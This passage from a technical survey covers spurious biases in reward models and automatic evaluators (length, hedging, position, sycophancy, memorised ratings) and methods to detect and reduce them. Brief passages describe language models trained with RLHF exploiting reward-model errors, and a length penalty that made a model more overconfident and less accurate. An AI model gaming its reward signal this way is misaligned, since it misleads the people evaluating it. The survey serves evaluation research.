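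The lists don't fit the definition of a spurious correlate neatly, because they were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. A developer who checked the training data for a preference for lists would have found none. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models make the same errors when they extrapolate to text far from their training data.

### Biases in newer reward models

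Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked the results in five open reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one of which led a public ranking at the time, and a fourth is from the research institute AllenAI. The fifth is an older model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

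The length test used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 180 words, a correct answer of about 170 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 480 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one. The last column gives the result after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Padded correct answer | Padded, after correction |
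|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the old bias towards long text, and its 83.7% score reflects only that bias. It couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when they had similar lengths. The four newer models are biased towards short text, probably because their developers overcorrected. Penalising padding is reasonable, since few people want 480 words on a school problem, but the penalty shouldn't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

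All five models also undervalued expressions of uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 percentage points, or 23 on average. When two answers were equally wrong, the models usually scored the confident one higher. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models scored the hedged version higher at most 6% of the time.

Answer order also affected accuracy. In multiple-choice mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions of the correct option was 28 points for DeBERTa and 8 to 17 points for the newer models.

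Sycophancy, or agreement with the user, was also common. Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that a reward model could answer correctly. The models then favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The older DeBERTa had the highest rate, but AllenAI's model was close at 58%.

The last bias is toward particular language models' writing styles. For each of ten language models, the researchers correlated the responses' rewards with how typical the responses were of that model's writing. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This is the weakest finding, because a response can resemble a good model's writing by being good. The correlations for a much smaller Qwen2.5 model were all negative, which fits that explanation.

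### What the correction did

Fein and colleagues corrected the reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over padded answers and over short ones, and scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1. The result is a direction p that stands for length. They then removed that direction from every new text:

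h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

On the mathematics problems, this correction closed most of the gap between short and padded answers for four models, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be significant. A similar correction for hedging cut the average loss of accuracy to nearly zero, but it also weakened the models' appropriate preference for direct correct answers. When Skywork-Llama-8B could identify the correct answer to a mathematics question, it scored the direct version above the hedged one every time before the correction and only 60% of the time after it.

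The method failed on sycophancy. On mathematics questions, it made AllenAI's model accept wrong suggestions more often (89% of the time, up from 76%) and helpful ones much less often (28%, down from 96%). Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user is too entangled with useful information for a single direction to capture.

They then tried the length correction, fitted only on mathematics, on RewardBench2, a benchmark that covers safety, reasoning and chat.

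| Reward model | Correlation of reward with length, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 → 0.067 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.465 → 0.496 | 69.8% → 69.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.296 → 0.305 | 85.4% → 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 → 0.441 | 79.8% → 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.267 → 0.305 | 89.4% → 89.5% |

For AllenAI's model, the correlation with length rose significantly, from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues consider this the intended effect of the correction, because the model had penalised long answers too heavily and now penalised them less. That was true in mathematics, but on RewardBench2 the model's rewards already rose with length before the correction, and rose faster after it.

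A higher correlation isn't necessarily worse, since longer answers on RewardBench2 may be better. Accuracy is a better guide, and it fell by 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues treat this as no meaningful loss, but only because they allowed a margin of 5 points. In another test, they had each reward model pick the best of 64 responses to general requests, this time with a length direction fitted on similar requests. A judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected model's picks for four of the five reward models, but for AllenAI's they won only 46% of the time. Given both results, the correction probably made AllenAI's model slightly worse outside mathematics.

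Removing one bias can also strengthen another during optimisation. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, with and without a penalty for length. The penalty shortened the responses, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered open-ended trivia questions less accurately, neither of which happened without the penalty. Skywork-Llama-8B is one of the reward models that undervalue hedged answers, and hedging takes extra words, so the penalty may have further discouraged it.

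### New domains and new tastes

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 suggest that reward models transfer unevenly. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which accuracy fell from 72.3% on familiar data to 70.3% when the researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the responses with random ones. The second result is harder to interpret, because random words can spoil the better response and make the original preference wrong.

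Models do much worse on creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested preferences between pieces of writing after removing differences in objective quality. Standard reward models, which output only a score, chose the preferred piece 52.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Across all the models tested, accuracy in individual genres ranged from 18% to 92%. A model that is right only 18% of the time responds to a consistent difference between the texts but scores it in the wrong direction, much as an evaluator that rewards literal translation does with jokes.

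*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models could adapt to different tastes within one task. For each request, language models wrote four responses that differed in features such as formality, length and technical detail. They also wrote four versions of the request, each suited to a different response. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise wording, and a casual explanation suits a request for material for a teenagers' safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the right response 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

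This doesn't show how reward models do with a new population of raters. Language models wrote the requests, people checked only a fifth of the items, and each request states what its author wants. A real group of users might have a preference that it never states.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why the choice of raters matters. If different raters rely on different irrelevant features, an algorithm can, under certain assumptions, isolate the features they all care about. But if every rater favours the same irrelevant feature, the data can't distinguish it from a genuine criterion, which is also the difficulty with an implicit standard.

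In related work, *Divergent Paths* (2026) trained a network to predict from the record of an AI agent's work whether the agent would succeed at a multi-step task. The predictions generalized to agents built on unfamiliar language models, and improved as the training data covered more models. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the network did no better than an untrained version of itself, regardless of the amount of training data. Noisy or biased raters can't explain this failure, because success is an objective outcome.

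### Where a judge's preferences come from

A prompted judge's biases must come from its earlier training or from how people prompt it. Position bias comes partly from prompting, because a judge often reads two responses and may favour the first or the second regardless of quality, while a reward model scores one response at a time. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore showed their judge, PaLM 2, every pair in both orders and took a majority vote over eight answers to each.

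The evidence on length is mixed. The judges that Singhal and colleagues used chose the longest of eight responses over an ordinary one 57% of the time on Stack, but showed no clear preference on the other two tasks. A longer answer to a technical question may be more useful. The judges' preferences in translation are harder to justify. They favored masculine forms, and some small judges favored literal translations of idioms.

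The prompting method can matter as much as the model. Zhou and Li tested the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a judge with four prompting methods, and its accuracy on pairs ranged from 44% to 67%. Asking for a separate score for each response gave the 44%, which is below chance, probably because such scores often tie and the benchmark counts a tie as an error.

A fine-tuned judge also inherits the limits of the ratings it was trained on. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained language models with both a large reward model, fitted to the same human preferences as the smaller reward models, and PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences. Both evaluators showed over-optimization from RLHF in some cases, but PaLM 2 showed it more often. The large reward model apparently shared some of the errors that the language models had learned to exploit. Without human ratings of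 the final outputs, the comparison can't show how often PaLM 2 was right.

Two benchmarks give conflicting results on which kind of evaluator handles unfamiliar preferences better. In *Beyond Correctness*, reward models that write out their reasoning before deciding reached 81.8%, 29 points above those that only output a score. In RMGAP, the score-only models did best, and writing was the hardest category for the models that generate a judgement. *Beyond Correctness* interprets its result as a sign that judging subjective quality requires written reasoning. But reasoning alone doesn't seem to be enough, because on the same benchmark, language models built for reasoning could not surpass models trained for the task. The RMGAP judges were mostly prompted general models, which may be one reason they did worse. Neither benchmark compares the two kinds of evaluator on human ratings from both a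 familiar and an unfamiliar domain, as the cross-domain translation study did.

Even that kind of comparison would be hard to interpret, because developers rarely disclose what a commercial judge was trained on. A domain that is new to a fitted evaluator may be familiar to the judge. The judge may also have learned from human preferences, since RLHF is standard in chatbot training. If it was trained with a reward model that favoured length, it may have learned to favour long answers when judging as well as when writing. Fein and colleagues did not study how much of a reward model's bias passes to the language model trained against it, so this remains a guess.

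## How can reliance on a spurious feature be detected?

A correlation between a feature and human ratings doesn't show that the evaluator uses the feature. Most tests for reliance use outputs whose quality differs from what the feature would predict. Researchers either search for such outputs in existing data or create them by editing.

### Models that see only part of the input

The hypothesis-only models that exposed the clues in SNLI are partial-input baselines, and the same method works on human ratings. A researcher trains a model from scratch on only one part of each example's input, then tests it on that same part (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019, *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*).

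*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced baselines of this kind for translation ratings and called them sentinel metrics. Besides the translation-only sentinel that WMT tested in 2025, other versions use only the source or only the reference. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), the translation-only sentinel ranks from 6th to 16th among the evaluators, depending on the measure of agreement, and the source-only sentinel ranks from 13th to 25th. The source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't distinguish good translations of that sentence from bad ones. It can do well only under a measure that also compares translations of different sentences, probably by predicting which sentences are hard to translate.

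A model that sees only the translation should beat chance, because the translation alone shows whether it is fluent, and fluency is part of quality. Beating chance therefore means something different here than it does in natural language inference. The warning sign is a full evaluator that barely outperforms the translation-only model. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of tests for inference data, points out that beating chance also doesn't reveal which clue the model used.

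The baseline's failure is even less informative, because a dataset can contain blatant shortcuts that the baseline can't find. Feng and colleagues built datasets like this. For one of them, they made three copies of each SNLI example, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model gets the same hypothesis with all three labels, so it can only guess, but a model given both sentences can get the label from the premise.

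A premise-only baseline would catch that shortcut, so they also hid the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. If the premise contained word A, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. Neither word alone predicts the label, so the premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines both fail, even though a model given both sentences can solve the dataset perfectly without understanding either one.

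SNLI itself contains milder cases. A BERT model that saw only the hypothesis classified 70.1% of examples correctly, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With that one extra word, the model solved 15% of the examples that had counted as "hard". For instance, it learned that "The young boy is crying" contradicts a premise ending in "camera", apparently because children in photo captions tend to smile at cameras.

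A summary-only baseline also can't measure the density of copied text in a summary, because density depends on both the summary and the article.

### Simple features beside the evaluator

A simpler test is to compute a few basic features for every rated output, such as length, copying and perplexity, and correlate each one with the ratings and with the evaluator's scores. If a feature predicts the ratings as well as the evaluator does, nobody has shown that the evaluator is worth using. Durmus and colleagues suggest that each research community agree on a standard set of features to report. This test covers only the features someone thought to include. It also doesn't show whether the evaluator relies on the feature or whether its scores and the feature both vary with quality.

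Partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left after removing a feature. For an evaluator E, human ratings H and a feature S, it is

[r(E,H) − r(E,S) × r(H,S)] / √[(1 − r(E,S)²)(1 − r(H,S)²)]

DAE correlates with the ratings at 0.38 and with density at 0.76. Durmus and colleagues describe density's own correlation with the ratings as similar to DAE's, so suppose that it is also 0.38. The result is

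(0.38 − 0.76 × 0.38) / √(0.42 × 0.86) = 0.091 / 0.60 = 0.15

Once density is removed, DAE's correlation with the human ratings is only about 0.15. The same calculation gives 0.18 for FactCC, so FactCC may add slightly more information beyond density than DAE does, even though it agrees less with the raters overall.

Copying partly causes faithfulness, so even a perfect judge would tend to score copied summaries higher. The partial correlation would discard this legitimate agreement along with the spurious agreement, so it isn't a fair estimate of DAE's contribution.

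Suppose true faithfulness correlates with density at 0.6. The evaluator does not use density. Its scores and the raters' scores each correlate with true faithfulness at 0.8, and their errors are unrelated. The evaluator and the raters then correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and each correlates with density at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Controlling for density lowers the correlation between the evaluator and the raters from 0.64 to 0.53, which could wrongly suggest that the evaluator relies on density.

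Partial correlation can also be too flattering. Whatever remains after removing density might come from another spurious feature, such as length.

### Holding the feature constant

A researcher can also compare only outputs that have about the same amount of the feature. To test for length, the researcher takes pairs of outputs for the same input whose lengths differ by less than 10%, and counts how often the evaluator and the raters prefer the same one. An evaluator that relies mainly on length will agree with the raters much less often on these pairs than on all pairs. Unlike partial correlation, this comparison doesn't assume that the feature and the ratings are linearly related.

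An evaluator may be less accurate on pairs of similar length even if it doesn't rely on length, because those outputs may also be closer in quality. The nine closely matched summarisation systems had this problem. Checking how well a second rater does on the same pairs shows how much of the drop comes from harder comparisons.

Splitting the data into groups can also reveal that a result depends on the mix of groups. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied judges that read the log of an AI agent's failed run and name the step where it went wrong. On a benchmark called AFTraj, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier that processed one step at a time each identified the correct step in 82 of 163 failures. These included both the agents' own failures and failures that the benchmark's creators had planted.

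| Method | Planted failures (108) | Natural failures (55) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step classifier | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

If the test had equal numbers of planted and natural failures, GPT-4.1 would lead 51% to 43%. The planted errors evidently leave traces in the wording of a single step. Subject matter may explain part of the difference, because every coding failure in the test was planted.

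If the developer can retrain the evaluator, Bell and colleagues offer a more formal comparison. They train one model normally and another with extra weight on examples from small groups, such as short outputs with high ratings. They then calculate

K = log(probability the reweighted model gives to the correct labels / probability the ordinary model gives to them)

using only the group where accuracy is worst. A high K means that the feature was getting in the way. K was 2.39 for CelebA, an image dataset, but −0.15 for MultiNLI, despite the known clues in its hypotheses. K concerns only the feature that defines the groups, and mistakes in labelling that feature make K less reliable.

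### Editing one thing at a time

Editing the evaluator's inputs gives the most direct evidence, because the researcher controls what changes. The score should stay about the same when an edit changes only the feature, and it should move when an edit changes only quality.

Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026), in *MetaDocEval*, applied both kinds of edit to machine translations from English into French, Spanish and German. Their harmless edit splits a sentence in two by changing a comma between independent clauses to a full stop. An evaluator with no preference would score the original higher about half the time. When scoring one sentence at a time, COMET preferred the original in 76% of documents and CometKiwi in 68%. These figures rose to 89% and 85% when the evaluators processed more sentences at once. The percentages measure only how often the score fell, so a tiny but consistent penalty would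 look as bad as a large one.

One of the harmful edits was duplicating a sentence. When the reference-free version of MetricX-24 scored one sentence at a time, it preferred the duplicated version more often than not. Dahan and colleagues attribute this to the link between score and length in MQM, but an evaluator that had learned this link should have scored the duplicated version worse because it is longer. The edit therefore shows that the evaluator has a preference, but not what causes it.

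An edit can also change more than the feature it was meant to change. Dahan and colleagues used a language model to change verb tenses, aiming to make the document inconsistent while keeping each sentence acceptable. A manual check found that 94% of the edited sentences from one translation system were still acceptable on their own, compared with 54% from a weaker system. An evaluator that penalised the weaker system's edited sentences might have been responding to bad grammar rather than to the inconsistency.

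Xu and Gao's tests on ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, show why researchers should measure accuracy as well as preferences. The benchmark's creators planted an error in each run and let the run continue, but the later steps contained no reasoning, so the last step with reasoning was the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. To move this cue without moving the error, Xu and Gao filled the later steps with relevant reasoning written by another language model.

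| Judge | Accuracy before | Points lost after the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 58.8% | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, prompted | 57.2% | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned twice | 99.7–100% | 31 and 36 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned twice | 99.7–100% | 98 and 99 |

Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, so the extra text itself wasn't very confusing. Unlike the prompted judges, the fine-tuned judges had learned to depend on the cue. But at most 8.4% of any fine-tuned judge's answers moved to the cue's new position, so counting only those answers would have made the cue look nearly harmless.

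Similar cues exist in other agent benchmarks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of failures in τ-bench have a decisive step that replaying the run can verify. For the rest, the label follows a convention that rules based only on a step's position can exploit.

A researcher can also edit the input and keep the output the same. If a summary's score hardly changes when an unrelated article replaces the real one, the evaluator isn't using the article. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) describes earlier work by Srikanth and Rudinger that used counterfactual examples to test whether inference models ignore the premise.

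### Leaving out systems, domains or raters

Random splits put every system, domain and rater in both the training and test data, so an evaluator can score well by learning patterns specific to them. A stricter test is to withhold all data from one system, domain or rater during training and then test the evaluator on that data, as Lowe and colleagues did with ADEM. For a fair comparison, a second evaluator should be trained on the same number of ratings, including some from the withheld group, and both evaluators should score the same test outputs. All outputs for one source text should be kept together in either the training or the test set.

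The same method works for annotators. Xu and Gao cite work by Geva, Goldberg and Berant, who tested models on examples from annotators missing from the training data. But with only two or three annotators, the result may depend heavily on which one the researcher leaves out.

This test can expose a problem that nobody suspected, but it doesn't identify the feature responsible. It also misses any feature that every group shares. For example, if all the raters reward long answers, leaving one of them out won't reveal that the evaluator relies on length.

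### Comparing with agreement among raters

An evaluator's correlation of 0.4 with human ratings could be poor or excellent, depending on how well the raters agree with each other. A second set of ratings for some of the outputs gives a measure of that agreement to compare with the evaluator's correlation. Schmidt and colleagues used this comparison across domains to distinguish a decline in the evaluator's performance from an increase in rating noise.

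An evaluator can agree with a human rater more closely than a second rater does, because random errors by either rater lower the agreement between them. By the earlier formula for noisy ratings, if two raters correlate at 0.5, an evaluator that correlates with true quality at 0.8 will correlate with one of them at 0.57.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, compared evaluators of image captions with held-out human ratings. Excluding captions with the lowest score, 22 of 31 evaluators agreed with the raters significantly less than other people did, and three agreed significantly more. Higher agreement can have a harmless cause, but it can also mean that the evaluator has learned the raters' habits, as the Specialist did.

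### An audit of image-captioning evaluators

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether evaluators had been tested on ratings from their training data, which is a more basic fault. A memorised rating is an extreme kind of spurious correlate, because recognising an example predicts its score only in that test set.

Researchers checked three collections of rated captions, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, for shared items. Developers trained the evaluator Polos on Polaris, DENEB on Nebula, and Pearl and Rigel on Spica. File names differ between the collections, so the researchers matched items by their image pixels and caption text. Spica's training set contained 68.4% of the items in Polaris's test set, and Nebula's contained 50.2%. Polaris's training set contained 43.3% of Spica's test items and 24.4% of Nebula's.

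Spica's training set and Polaris's test set have the same average rating for 96.7% of the captions they share. The overlap is 68.4% of individual ratings but 32% of distinct captions, because the shared captions had many ratings each and most of the others had only one.

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues retrained Pearl and DENEB without the duplicates. A lower score would not prove memorisation, since removing any data can weaken a model. They therefore separated test items that had been in the training data from those with new images. They also trained a control version of Pearl after removing the same number of similar items but keeping the duplicates. The table shows each version's advantage in Kendall correlation, multiplied by 100, over the version trained without duplicates.

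| Version | Duplicated test items | Items with new images |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl, original training set | +6.4 | +1.2 |
| Pearl, control | +7.4 | +0.2 |
| DENEB, original training set | +0.9 | +0.6 |

Pearl's extra gain on duplicated items was 5.2 points, and the control shows that a smaller training set can't explain it. DENEB's was 0.3 points, which could be chance. Pearl's gain on duplicated items grew with each pass over the training data, from 2.5 points after the first to 10.4 after the fifth, although only one training run of each kind lasted five passes.

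Repetition partly explains the difference between Pearl and DENEB. Spica stores each rating separately, so Pearl was trained on a duplicated caption about 6.4 times per pass, while DENEB was trained on it once. The type of model also matters, since a small neural network gained 8.4 points from Spica's duplicates and 3.2 from Nebula's, while a linear model gained about 2 from either.

The papers that introduced the four evaluators are largely unaffected by overlap between training and test data, because each tested its own evaluator on sets with almost none. Overlap becomes a problem when later papers compare evaluators across collections. Several report Polos's scores on Nebula's test set, a quarter of which was in Polos's training data.

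**What the correlation measures.** About a quarter of the items in the three recent test sets have the lowest possible score, mostly because the caption doesn't match the image at all. Zhang and colleagues split Kendall correlation into two parts, one for spotting these captions and one for ranking the rest:

τ = w₁ × (2 × AUC − 1) + w₂ × τ(rest)

AUC is the chance that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen better caption above a randomly chosen worst one. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend only on the test set. For the best evaluator on Polaris, the sum is about

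0.45 × (2 × 0.967 − 1) + 0.55 × 0.33 = 0.42 + 0.18 = 0.60

Spotting the worst captions accounts for 70% of the reported correlation. Nearly all recent evaluators do this well, and it is easy. On Polaris and Spica, comparing a caption's text with the human references, without the image, separated captions whose only rating was the lowest from all the others with an AUC of 0.98.

The researchers also fitted a linear baseline to features from SigLIP, an existing image-and-text network that they left unchanged. The baseline was a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. It scored 0.3 to 2.1 points higher than Polos, DENEB and Pearl on all three recent test sets, though several of these leads were too small to be significant. Across six test sets, the regression was significantly better in 8 of 18 comparisons and significantly worse in one.

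The regression had an advantage because it used SigLIP, which is newer than the network behind Polos. When the regression used the same features as Polos, the two roughly tied on the recent test sets. This suggests that Polos's more complicated design adds little on those sets, and that much of a learned evaluator's score comes from its pretrained network.

**The protocol.** Zhang and colleagues propose five rules:

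1. Rank a learned evaluator on a test set only if its training data contained none of that set's items. Retrain it if necessary, or list it without a rank.
2. Report agreement on all items and on those above the lowest score. Where captions have several ratings, also report how often the evaluator picks the better of two captions for the same image.
3. Compare evaluators on the same random resamples of images, correct for the number of comparisons, and state which evaluators the test can't separate from the best.
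4. Train each learned evaluator at least three times, and explain how you chose which saved version to test.
5. Show how well people agree on the same items, without treating that as an upper limit.

They then re-ranked 33 evaluators. The table gives some of the ranks on all items.

| Evaluator | Polaris | Spica | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert | Composite | Flickr8k-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, prompted with references | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 4 | 3 |
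| Ridge regression on SigLIP features | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| Pearl | 12 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Rigel, a fine-tuned judge (better of two versions) | – | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Prompted judges that saw the reference captions took the top three places on each recent test set. Rigel has no rank there because its only released version was trained on Spica. Pearl came 12th on Polaris, but would have come first if the duplicates had been left in its training data.

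InternVL's 17th place on Flickr8k-Expert comes mostly from the lowest-scored captions, which make up 58% of that set. Prompted judges were worse at spotting these than at ranking the rest. Their lead elsewhere is uncertain because they may have seen the images and reference captions during pretraining. Changing how InternVL's score was read also changed its Flickr8k-Expert result by 2.4 to 3.0 points, more than many of the gaps between evaluators.

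### Finding features nobody has listed

Most of these tests start with a suspected feature, and language models can now help suggest candidates. *BiasScope* (2026) uses them to search automatically for unknown biases in language-model judges, and reports finding such biases across model families and sizes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's preferences on 50 pairs of responses. After filtering the explanations with counterfactuals, it grouped them into six possible biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty.

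Features found by these methods still need to be confirmed on new ratings or by editing, because some will match the original ratings only by chance. By the earlier rule of thumb, the best of 50 irrelevant features will correlate with 300 ratings at about 0.16, as large as the partial correlation left for DAE. A search will also miss any feature that a language model can't recognise or put into words.

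### An order for a few hundred ratings

Suppose a practitioner has 300 rated outputs and wants to know whether an existing evaluator is safe to use on them. It makes sense to start with the checks that take almost no work, then put most of the effort into testing edited outputs, which requires few ratings and gives the clearest answer.

1. **Look for duplicates.** Match the outputs and sources against the evaluator's training data, if it is public, by content instead of file name.
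2. **Get some second ratings.** Ask another person to rate about 100 of the outputs, to show how much agreement is realistic.
3. **Try simple features.** Correlate length, copying and a few other features with the ratings and with the evaluator's scores. Partial correlations are only a rough screen at this size. With 300 independent ratings, a value of 0.15 has a 95% interval from about 0.04 to 0.26.
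4. **Compare matched pairs.** For any feature that stands out, check the evaluator on pairs that have similar amounts of it. Six summaries for each of 50 articles give 750 pairs, though far fewer will match.
5. **Edit about 100 outputs.** Change only the suspected feature, and have someone confirm that quality stayed the same. An evaluator with no preference would usually favour the edited version between 40 and 60 times. Then make a second set of edits that damage quality and leave the feature alone.
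6. **Separate the groups.** Calculate agreement for each system, domain and rater. A practitioner who trained the evaluator can also retrain it with whole groups left out.
7. **Train a partial-input baseline last.** A neural network trained from scratch on 300 ratings will probably fail even if the data contain strong clues, so its failure would mean very little. A ridge regression on features from a pretrained network has a better chance of finding them.

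## What reduces the reliance, and at what cost?

A developer who finds that an evaluator relies on length can change the ratings it learns from, change how it learns, or correct its scores afterwards. The developer can also avoid fitting a large model to a few ratings. Most of these remedies reduce accuracy somewhat in cases where length was a useful guide.

### Changing the mix of ratings

More varied ratings include good outputs that lack the feature and bad outputs that have it. A modest number can help, as with the humour ratings in the two-genre example and the 1,000 medical ratings that improved COMET.

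A developer can rebalance existing ratings without collecting new ones, as ADEM's developers did for length. Suppose 1,000 ratings cover 400 good long outputs, 400 bad short ones, 100 good short ones and 100 bad long ones. If each of the 200 rarer outputs counts four times, length no longer predicts quality. But the repeated ratings add no information, and the balanced set is equivalent to only about 640 equally weighted ratings. This figure comes from a standard formula for effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which here is 1,600²/4,000.

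Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, chose the weights differently. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents right and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. On its Easy split the right answer has the richer style, on Normal the styles match, and on Hard the wrong answer has the richer style. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs, then sample many slightly different versions of it that still fit the data well.
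2. For each training pair, check whether the versions that fit it better also do better on each RM-Bench split. This covariance, called a susceptibility, estimates how the benchmark results would change if the pair counted for more.
3. Solve for the weights that should make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard.
4. Retrain with those weights. If a weight is negative, swap the preferred and rejected responses.

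The researchers tried one version with three targets, one per split, and another with fifteen, which also separated the splits by subject. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
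| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, accuracy rose on the Hard split by almost exactly as much as it fell on the Easy split. The largest loss was on safety questions that a model should answer, where accuracy on the Easy split fell from 96% to 52%. Full answers to these questions are longer than refusals, so length had predicted the better response well. Wang and colleagues traced the loss largely to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

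Weights based on length alone did worse. They overcorrected, leaving the model more accurate on Hard than on Easy, and lowered its RewardBench2 score by more. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the targets and to measure the gain, and they consulted RewardBench2 when choosing their settings, so the results don't show how the retrained model would do on a benchmark they hadn't used.

### Edited pairs and ties

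A developer can also create the missing counterexamples, for instance by padding a response without changing its content and telling the evaluator that the two versions are equally good. In a Bradley–Terry model, a tie can count as half a win for each response. If P is the probability that the first one wins, the loss is

−½ ln P − ½ ln(1 − P)

This is smallest at P = ½, when both responses get the same score.

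The two-feature example shows how much ties can help. Suppose the evaluator learns from pairs of outputs by least squares, and half of the pairs are ties in which the outputs differ in length as much as they do in ordinary pairs. The quality signal X is the same for both outputs if the developer makes the tie by editing only the length, but it differs because of noise if the tie consists of two separate outputs that are equally good. The last three columns give agreement with true quality.

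| Ties added | Weight on length ÷ weight on X | Training domain | Length and quality unrelated | Relation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Separate outputs | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Edited versions | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

Edited versions help more because length is the only feature in them that can mislead the evaluator. Ties between separate outputs also train the evaluator to rely less on X.

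Training on edited responses lowers performance in the training domain only slightly, provided the edits don't change quality. If padding makes a response worse, labeling the padded and original versions a tie teaches the evaluator to tolerate padding. Edits can also introduce a new shortcut. For example, BERT learned from HANS-like examples that a passive premise means no entailment.

Ties can also help in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes an analysis by Moya and colleagues (2026), who traced a DPO model's reliance on a spurious feature to an average bias towards the feature and to the feature's correlation with the qualities that matter. They found that training on ties reduces this reliance in aggregate. Individual ties differ in their effect, so *Selective Tie Learning*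 selects which ties to train on from a fixed pool when the training budget is limited.

### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal makes it harder for the evaluator to represent the spurious feature, without changing the ratings. Durmus and colleagues used it to build a summary checker that relies less on density, a measure of copied text. They trained the language model Electra on FactCC's automatically generated data.

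An encoder turns the article and summary into a list of numbers. One output layer uses those numbers to predict whether the article supports the summary, and a second uses them to predict the summary's density. The density layer, called the adversary, learns in the ordinary way. But when its error signal reaches the encoder, the training program flips the sign, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes density harder to predict. Each encoder weight changes by

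−η × (g_faithfulness − λ × g_density)

where each g is the slope of a prediction loss with respect to that weight, η is the step size and λ is the strength of the reversal. Suppose raising one weight would lower the faithfulness loss at a rate of 3 and the density loss at a rate of 5. The slopes are then −3 and −5. Ordinary training, with λ = 0, raises the weight. With λ = 1, the bracket becomes −3 + 5 = 2, so training lowers it. The researchers increased λ gradually from 0 to 1.

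The finished checker's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with density, less than half that of FactCC's or DAE's scores. The next table shows how often the checker ranked pairs of summarisation systems correctly.

| Evaluator | All pairs | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| Same model without the adversary | 78% | 28% |
| Same model with the adversary | 85% | 59% |

Accuracy on the hard pairs improves a lot, but there are at most 36 of them, so 59% is about 21 correct, little better than the 18 expected from guessing. The adversary seems to have removed the checker's tendency to choose the wrong system, but a result this close to chance doesn't show that the checker can choose the right one.

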